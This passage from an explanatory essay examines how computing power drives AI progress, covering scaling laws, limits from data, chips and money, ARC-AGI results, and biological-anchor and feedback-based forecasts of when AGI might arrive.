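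Davidson's most important reply is that progress depends on the number of experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and these grow as fast as the models do. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is evidence against the idea that every discovery needs a nearly full-size test. It is weaker evidence that progress doesn't need compute, because if Gundlach and colleagues are right, growing compute budgets produced much of the measured progress and could have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

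The size of the ceiling is also very uncertain. Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which means a ceiling of at least 32 if compute and labour have equal weight. But nobody has measured compute's weight well, and it greatly affects the result. At σ = 0.83, a weight of 0.1 raises the ceiling to 100,000, and a weight of 0.9 lowers it to 1.7.

Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably would not stop an acceleration early on, but could well stop it later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Davidson and Houlden later considered smaller jumps, and estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

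### AI agents as research labour

Companies can now use compute to add research labour by running AI agents. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the labour term L becomes the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats compute for running AI researchers, compute for their experiments and compute for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks.

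OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available compute had also grown, so the agents may not be the only cause. OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved other projects onto about 85% of the freed chips, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

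*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports measurements OpenAI published in November, in which AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

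Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research is done by AI. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and its model Claude studied how staff carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

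Claude graded its own share of the work, and outsiders can check very little of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Even if AI does a large share of the work, research does not necessarily speed up by as much. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a disagreement about what doubling the pace would take. Anthropic estimated that doubling would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which the post takes to mean researchers working about 40 times as fast. The post's own guess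 is that five times as fast would be enough. This largely repeats the dispute about σ, since the gain from faster researchers depends on how soon they run short of compute.

Companies whose agents do more of the research have not cut back on hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate of almost $10 billion for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

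## The record of AI scaling and its limits

Companies have multiplied the compute used for their best models for well over a decade, and the results are the most direct evidence for the contribution claim. The record also shows where the extra compute came from, which affects how long the growth can last.

### Growth rates in late 2026

Training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The table lists related growth rates.

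| Quantity | Growth per year | Range or other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 4- to 6-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold for investment in computing hardware |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.5-fold over six decades of computing |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | Up to 6-fold |
| Effective compute | About 10-fold | 12- to 36-fold for frontier training runs |

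The first three rates come from Epoch AI, which gives the range for training compute as a 90% confidence interval. The alternative estimates for investment and chips come from Genewein and colleagues, as do all the figures for efficiency and effective compute except the last range.

The first three rates are consistent with each other. If a company spends 3.5 times as much on chips that offer 1.49 times as much performance per dollar, it gets about 5.2 times the compute. On a log scale, cheaper computation accounts for only about a quarter of this growth, and higher spending for the rest. Moravec and Vinge expected growth to come mostly from falling prices, but falling prices alone would have multiplied training compute by about seven in five years, instead of by 3,000.

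The rate for chips has not been steady. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Barnett's figure from his study of past innovations is noticeably lower, at 1.3-fold a year.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three factors in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call this estimate conservative and warn that the uncertainties compound. For frontier training runs, the low estimates for training compute and algorithms combine to 12-fold growth a year, and the high ones to 36-fold. Over ten years, that threefold difference would grow to a factor of 59,000. The multiplication also does not account for the scale dependence found in the experiments with LSTMs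 and transformers.

### Why two rising trends do not prove cause

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. According to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 161 in June 2026, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, Epoch AI estimated that the highest score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For models without this ability, the rate was 6 points a year.

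Compute and capability have risen together, but so have the number of AI researchers and the amount of training data, because the same money pays for compute, researchers and data. Capability can also drive compute, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. OpenAI has published two graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord replied that growing revenue probably determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

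After September 2024, the ECI began to rise more than twice as fast, even though training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Something besides total training compute must therefore have changed. The likely causes are a new training method and longer computation for each answer, both of which use compute differently.

Experiments can separate these causes by training many models that differ only in their size and the amount of text they learn from.

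### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As in the formula for LSTMs and transformers, E is the error that no model can remove. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training. Together, these two terms make up the reducible error.

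Training a language model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, so the total compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to learn from less text. DeepMind's 2022 paper "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" recommended increasing model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. OpenAI's 2020 study had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text.

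To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Under a corrected version of the formula, the reducible error is about 0.157 for Chinchilla and 0.182 for Gopher. A well-balanced model would need about 2.3 times as much compute to get the same improvement, so dividing the compute better between parameters and data helped more than doubling the hardware would have.

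*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the formula. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from a published graph, using the colour of each dot to work out a model's error. The original formula fitted these data poorly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which their other two methods supported. The program that fitted the formula had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The early stop also explained the original's very narrow confidence intervals, which would have required some 600,000 training runs.

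| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the Chinchilla formula's advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The formula is less reliable for predicting the error of much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grew. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. In one test that extrapolated far beyond a limited set of training runs, its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but the two did about equally well when fitted to a fuller set.

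Developers no longer closely follow the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run, so many developers choose that approach even though it uses the training budget less efficiently.

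### The compute needed to halve the error

The formula also gives the price of further improvement. With the best division of compute, the two reducible terms shrink at the same rate. N then grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and substituting this into A/N^α gives

reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the original coefficients, the exponent is about −0.155, so halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times the compute. The corrected coefficients give an exponent of about −0.178, so halving the error takes about 50 times the compute.

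At fivefold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 2.4 years. If companies stopped raising their budgets and relied only on cheaper chips, it would take almost ten years. Without better software, the kind of hardware progress Moravec described would therefore halve a language model's reducible error about once a decade.

Halving a language model's reducible error takes about 90 times the compute, but exhaustive program search scales much worse. The same increase lets the search reach programs only 6.5 bits longer, which is less than one byte. Ten such increases would cut the model's reducible error by a factor of about 1,000 but extend the search by only 65 bits. The search also returns nothing useful until it finds a program that works, whereas training improves the model throughout. The scaling record therefore supports the contribution claim in a way that AIXItl, which relies on exhaustive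 search, cannot.

However, prediction error is an imperfect guide to ability. Halving Chinchilla's reducible error would lower its total error from 1.97 to 1.90, or about 4%, and the formula does not specify what a model with that lower error could do. Epoch AI has cited research by Owen in which average scores on broad collections of tasks rose fairly predictably with scale, although some narrow abilities appeared suddenly. Such averages help with short-range predictions but do not identify the level of error at which a model becomes AGI.

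### Diminishing returns

Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling laws describe poor but very predictable returns. In OpenAI's 2020 study, the error fell with the 20th root of compute, so reducing it from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. This is far more than the factor of 50 or 90 because the 2020 formula includes the error that no model can remove. Ord also noted that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it. Computer scientists usually consider a method brute force if it needs exponentially more resources for steady gains.

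He added that better algorithms had not changed this pattern, since they reduced the compute needed by a constant factor but left the exponent the same. The transformer seems to be an exception, because its error fell faster with compute than the LSTM's did.

Ord explains the paradox by saying that companies had a lot of room to spend more and that the possible benefits were enormous. Practical value can also grow much faster than accuracy. A program with a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a 100-step task finishes the task 13% of the time. If the chance of a mistake falls to 1%, it finishes 37% of the time, almost three times as often.

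The ECI fits Ord's description well. It has risen by a steady number of points a year while training compute has multiplied, so each additional point has required a larger absolute increase in compute. But diminishing returns have not slowed progress over time, because spending has grown fast enough to offset them. The objection is therefore strongest as a warning about what happens when spending can no longer grow this fast.

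### The price of reinforcement learning

After pretraining, the initial training on text, models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Ord made a more specific prediction about this second stage. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, compares two graphs that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The training curve of OpenAI's next model, o3, was consistent with this.

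In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from each attempt. If it writes a million tokens and receives only a pass or a fail, it gains at most one bit of information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that each operation on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information as in pretraining.

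Reinforcement learning had still improved models with little extra compute because it started from almost nothing. If a developer uses one unit of compute on it for every 100 units of pretraining, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. Once both take 100 units, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, this would require about five years of the world's electricity production. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase that would add little to total compute.

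Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's estimate depends on a few points from graphs whose compute axes have no numbers. In a smaller experiment, a better algorithm had more than doubled the slope of such a curve. Epoch AI also disputed that long chains of reasoning would remain expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, but cautioned that benchmarks may overstate the ability of smaller models.

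In February 2026 Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" that year and appreciable slowing only from 2027. The 2026 benchmarks show no slowdown. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and credited the model to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This counts against Ord's 2025 view that scaling pretraining had stalled. But he had also predicted that scores might keep rising on tests that ignore cost, and his main forecast starts in 2027. The scores also do not show how much of the gain came from more compute rather than better methods.

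### The supply of human text

Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the text must grow about 2.2-fold each year. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with that much compute at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 41 trillion tokens.

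Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expects developers to exhaust them between 2026 and 2032, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. At the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, a single training run would use all of this text at about 54 times Grok 4's compute, which is less than three years of growth at the current rate. Developers who use ten times as many tokens per parameter, to make their models cheaper to run, would reach the limit at about five times Grok 4's compute.

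Epoch AI was less worried about running out of data in its older work. It argued that compute would usually run short first, and cited an estimate that lower-quality internet text could last until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. Developers can also train on images and video or have models generate new data. Genewein and colleagues think that data from a model's interactions in simulations and the real world might replace human text relatively smoothly.

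The corrected formula offers some support for this optimism. If a model were trained on 300 trillion tokens, limited training data would add only about 0.011 to its error, a fifteenth of Chinchilla's total reducible error. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the training runs behind the formula, but it suggests that most of the gain from more text comes before the text runs out.

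Reinforcement learning has reduced the need for human text, because a model can learn from its own attempts after a program grades them. Models kept improving through 2026, so a shortage of text has not stopped progress so far. Reinforcement learning works much better for mathematics and programming than for tasks that no program can grade. Ord observed that benchmarks also become less representative, because companies train hardest on abilities that are easy to test. Epoch AI likewise thought data was more likely to run short for particular tasks, such as controlling robots, than for AI as a whole.

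### Chips, power and money

Since 2024 the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. The leading companies have made up the difference partly by taking a larger share of the chips and partly by training for longer, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories still do not use most of the world's AI compute, so they can keep increasing their share for a few years. After that, growth in their compute would depend on total chip production. Companies already invest almost $1 trillion a year in AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks that further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

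Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI sees little economic reason to train for more than about nine months. If the trend continues, frontier models will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

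Those chips need buildings and electricity. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The biggest sites now need almost a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2, a much smaller increase than fivefold annual growth would require by then, though companies can combine several sites for one training run.

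The cost of training sets the clearest limit. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost rises 3.5-fold a year, a run five and a half years later will cost about $1 trillion. A company could justify spending that much only if AI already produced a very large income, or if investors were confident that it soon would.

These limits had not stopped the growth by November 2026, when Epoch AI wrote that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. The industry has so far found the money and chips each year, which counts against predictions of an immediate halt. But since higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, a slowdown in investment would reduce that growth much more than a slowdown in chip design.

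### Whether scaling lacks an essential ingredient

Other critics think that scaled-up versions of current methods would not become AGI even with unlimited chips. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result is good evidence that researchers had not reached a consensus in favour of scaling, but weaker evidence about what scaling can do, especially since "current approaches" have changed. Reasoning models were only about six months old when the survey came out.

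Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that an age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that 100 times the scale would transform everything, but he expected this research to use very large computers. He therefore rejected the idea that compute is enough without denying that it contributes to progress.

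Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has long argued that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because the models produce text one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens stays on track with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

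The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, because a model that notices a mistake can correct it. Ord had proposed a similar rule for AI agents, in which the risk of failure is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this rule, an agent that completes half of 70-minute tasks should complete 99% of one-minute tasks. Ord later credited Gus Hamilton with showing fairly convincingly that the risk falls as a task goes on. Long chains of reasoning also raise models' scores, whereas the formula implies that they should sharply lower them.

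LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little information about the physical world, so AI needs to learn models of the world from video and other sensory data. High scores in mathematics and programming do not show that this argument is wrong. But it matters less for AGI as defined here, because the definition concerns cognitive tasks, and people do many of those entirely on a computer.

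### The ARC-AGI tests

AI researcher François Chollet turned his criticism of scaling into a series of tests, whose results make that criticism easier to judge. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises his view that falling computing costs drove the breakthroughs of the 2010s, but that a focus on ever larger models then blurred the difference between memorised skills and general intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

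François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns something new. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out how each game works and what its goal is. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defines AGI more strictly than usual, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

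At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI would need new ideas. In May 2026 the best models had almost no success on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often understood the effect of a single action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores since then.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
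|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

Language models learned to play unfamiliar games within four months of the low scores in May, so those scores did not prove that they couldn't. Chollet's narrower claim about pretraining holds up better, because the successful models also relied on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. His critics can reply that these methods also use compute, and that developers added them to language models instead of replacing those models.

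ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used it to plan. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, and reports that brute-force methods still do. MC-AIXI, for example, took thousands of cycles to learn a simple maze. But the comparison counts only actions during the game, not the enormous amount of text Astra had learned from beforehand.

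Changing the software around the model also raised Astra's score while reducing the computation. With ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. When the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, the score rose to 99.9% and the cost fell to about $19,000. On the games that both set-ups solved, the second used 49% fewer tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet had already accepted such general-purpose settings as fair, provided that all customers can use them and that nobody developed them for the test.

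ARC Prize called Astra a step change in ability but did not declare it AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world work. The organisation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

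## Forecasts of AGI built on computing power

Forecasting when AGI will become possible requires projecting how much compute companies will have and estimating R, the compute that AGI requires. Estimating R is harder because nobody can measure it before AGI exists. Most forecasters have therefore based their estimates on the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, or on the evolution that produced it.

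### Estimates from the brain and from evolution

Moravec based his 1998 estimate on the retina, which does work similar to that of robot-vision programs. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14 instructions per second. The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that programs could imitate the rest of the brain with as little computation, relative to its size, as the retina requires.

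Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published a broader study in 2020. One of his methods starts from synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a simulation might need 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Epoch AI uses Carlsmith's central figure of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s.

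A single Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. By that estimate, the Colossus 2 data centre has the computing power of about 1.5 million brains. Moravec correctly forecast that hardware would match the brain in the 2020s, but AGI did not arrive as soon as the hardware did. One reason is that these estimates cover only the computing power needed to run a mind that has already learned, not the learning itself. A person of about 30 has lived for a billion seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 10^24 FLOP.

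Even that may be too low, because a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, and developers who don't know how to design one might have to repeat part of the evolutionary process. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending mainly on how detailed the simulated neurons must be. The low figure is almost seven billion times the speed of Colossus 2. Engineers could presumably search more efficiently than evolution, which relies on random mutations that each take a generation to test.

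Evolution, a blind process, produced intelligence with a finite amount of computation, but Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this amount may not be an upper limit for developing AGI, because Earth may have been lucky. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone asking how likely it was would live on a planet where it had evolved, so its success on Earth is weak evidence about the odds. In that case, a developer who repeated Earth's history without its luck might need a trillion attempts, which would raise the estimate by 12 orders of magnitude.

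This selection effect distorts some evidence less. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, although their ancestors separated from ours long before any of these groups became clever. Humans could exist without clever octopuses or crows, so these animals' abilities suggest that evolution can reach that level fairly easily. But this evidence covers only the earlier steps, not language or science, which evolved once. How much the remaining luck matters also depends on disputed theories about reasoning from one's own existence. The evolutionary figure is therefore a much less secure upper limit on the computing power needed for AGI than it appears.

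### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, combined comparisons of this kind in a 2020 report usually called "Bio Anchors". She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, which is not quite the same as AGI. Her method had five steps.

1. Estimate the compute needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using several biological comparisons, or anchors.
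2. Give each anchor a weight according to its plausibility.
3. Lower the requirements each year as algorithms improve.
4. Project how much compute the largest training run can use, from the falling price of computation and the growing budgets of developers.
5. For each year, add up the probability that the requirement is no greater than the compute available.

This is the threshold model with a range of values for R instead of a single one. Three of the anchors concern a neural network that does about 10^16 operations per second, ten times as many as the brain. Training such a network might take around 10^14 examples. If each example takes one second of experience, the total is 10^16 × 10^14 × 1 = 10^30 FLOP. If the network has to act for 17 minutes before getting feedback, the total is a thousand times higher, and if it has to act for 12 days, the total is a million times higher.

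The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but with feedback that takes much longer to arrive. Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying about 10^25 operations per second, the total for all nervous systems alive at one time, by 10^16 seconds. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, gives this anchor as 10^45, but the product is 10^41. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for nearly all of these operations.

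The last two columns of the table show when training runs would reach each anchor if effective compute grew at a constant rate from the 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Reached at 3.6-fold growth a year | Reached at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% | 2022 | 2021 |
| Network, one second per example | 10^30 | 20% | 2033 | 2027 |
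| Network, 17 minutes per example | 10^33 | 30% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Network, 12 days per example | 10^36 | 15% | 2043 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was too low. Her median date was in the early 2050s. This is later than the table suggests because she expected budgets to grow more slowly after a few years and used a wide range for each anchor, with the table's figures for the three networks near the bottom of their ranges.

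### What happened when training runs reached the anchors

Training GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 20 times the lifetime anchor. The model was far more capable than GPT-3 but was not AGI. A human lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough with the methods of 2023, which is consistent with the low weight Cotra had assigned to this anchor.

The next anchor, 10^30 FLOP, is harder to judge because it refers to the methods of 2020. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same training would have taken about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is within a factor of ten of the anchor. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs of 2026 would be at or near it. Astral Codex Ten argues that an anchor based on seconds is already ruled out because AI systems can do most tasks that take people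 seconds, and many that take an hour, without being AGI.

That conclusion confuses two kinds of duration. Cotra's horizon is how much experience a network needs in training before it gets useful feedback, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Language models get feedback on every token during pretraining, yet they have learned to do tasks that last hours. If anything, this supports the lower anchors.

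The largest error was in the growth rate of effective compute. John Crox compared the assumptions with data for 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra, and later Tom Davidson, had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They had forecast spending and chip prices well, but had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by 200%. Correcting only the efficiency estimate raises the forecast growth rate to about 8.3-fold a year and moves the date for 10^33 FLOP in the table from 2038 to 2031.

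Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. Later research seems to point the other way. According to Astral Codex Ten, it found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks and is faster on hard ones, which leave more room for improvement.

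The blogger nostalgebraist had objected that the model merely repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute grows for long enough, it eventually meets any requirement, even that of rerunning evolution. The 2012 argument about AIXItl has the same weakness, but Cotra's central anchors need about ten more orders of magnitude of compute rather than hundreds of doublings, so growth does not have to last for centuries. Astral Codex Ten agrees more with nostalgebraist's remark that the model's impressive structure depended on a few rough guesses, including the one about algorithms.

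Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities like algorithmic progress instead of ranges that could change over time. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Wider ranges would have shown how much the median depended on one poorly studied number, though they would not have made the median right.

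### Whether brains are a useful guide at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected this approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and computers use operations so differently that the number a brain needs is no guide to the number a computer needs. As an analogy, he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, people would build AGI after finding a new method, and the compute required would depend on that method.

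Averaging several anchors does not resolve this objection. Averaging helps when the estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity, because their errors partly cancel. If none of the estimates is reliably connected to the compute AGI needs, they can all be wrong in the same direction, and weighting them only makes the result look more precise.

One reply is that operations are a better basis for comparison than watts. AI capability has risen with training compute over many orders of magnitude, whereas a computer's power supply is almost no guide to what its programs can do. Cotra's estimates also allowed for AI that works very differently from the brain. They spanned 17 orders of magnitude, from the computation in a single lifetime to that in the whole of evolution.

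Astral Codex Ten adds that no change of method has yet made effective compute useless as a measure. Progress has been fairly smooth, though it sped up around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that reasoning models were such a change, since developers began improving models through longer answers and reinforcement learning as well as larger pretraining runs. The break was smaller than Yudkowsky's essay led readers to expect, but a model of training compute alone did not predict it.

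Yudkowsky was right that forecasting AGI for the 2050s was too late. He expected it well before then because, if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first. So far, existing methods have improved quickly enough to bring the expected date forward without being replaced.

Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. At 3.6-fold annual growth, an estimate of R that is a thousand times too low makes the forecast more than five years too early. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the same error makes it less than three years too early. A rough biological comparison can give a useful date while growth is fast. If growth slows before compute reaches R, the date becomes very sensitive to the anchor.

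### Davidson's model of feedback from automation

Cotra assumed that AI itself does not affect the growth of compute or the improvement of algorithms. Davidson dropped that assumption in his 2023 model, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to 2030.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* explain the mechanism. AI's capability depends on the effective compute used to train it, and more capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This has three effects:

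- AI earns more money, so companies invest more in training it
- AI speeds up work on chips, so computation gets cheaper
- AI speeds up work on algorithms, so each operation achieves more.

Each effect raises effective compute, which makes AI more capable. The model therefore forecasts both the date of the transition to AGI and its speed. Davidson measured the speed as the time between AI that could automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He called the additional effective compute needed to get from the first to the second the "difficulty gap" and expressed it in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Dividing the gap by the yearly growth of effective compute, also in OOM, gives the length of the transition in years.

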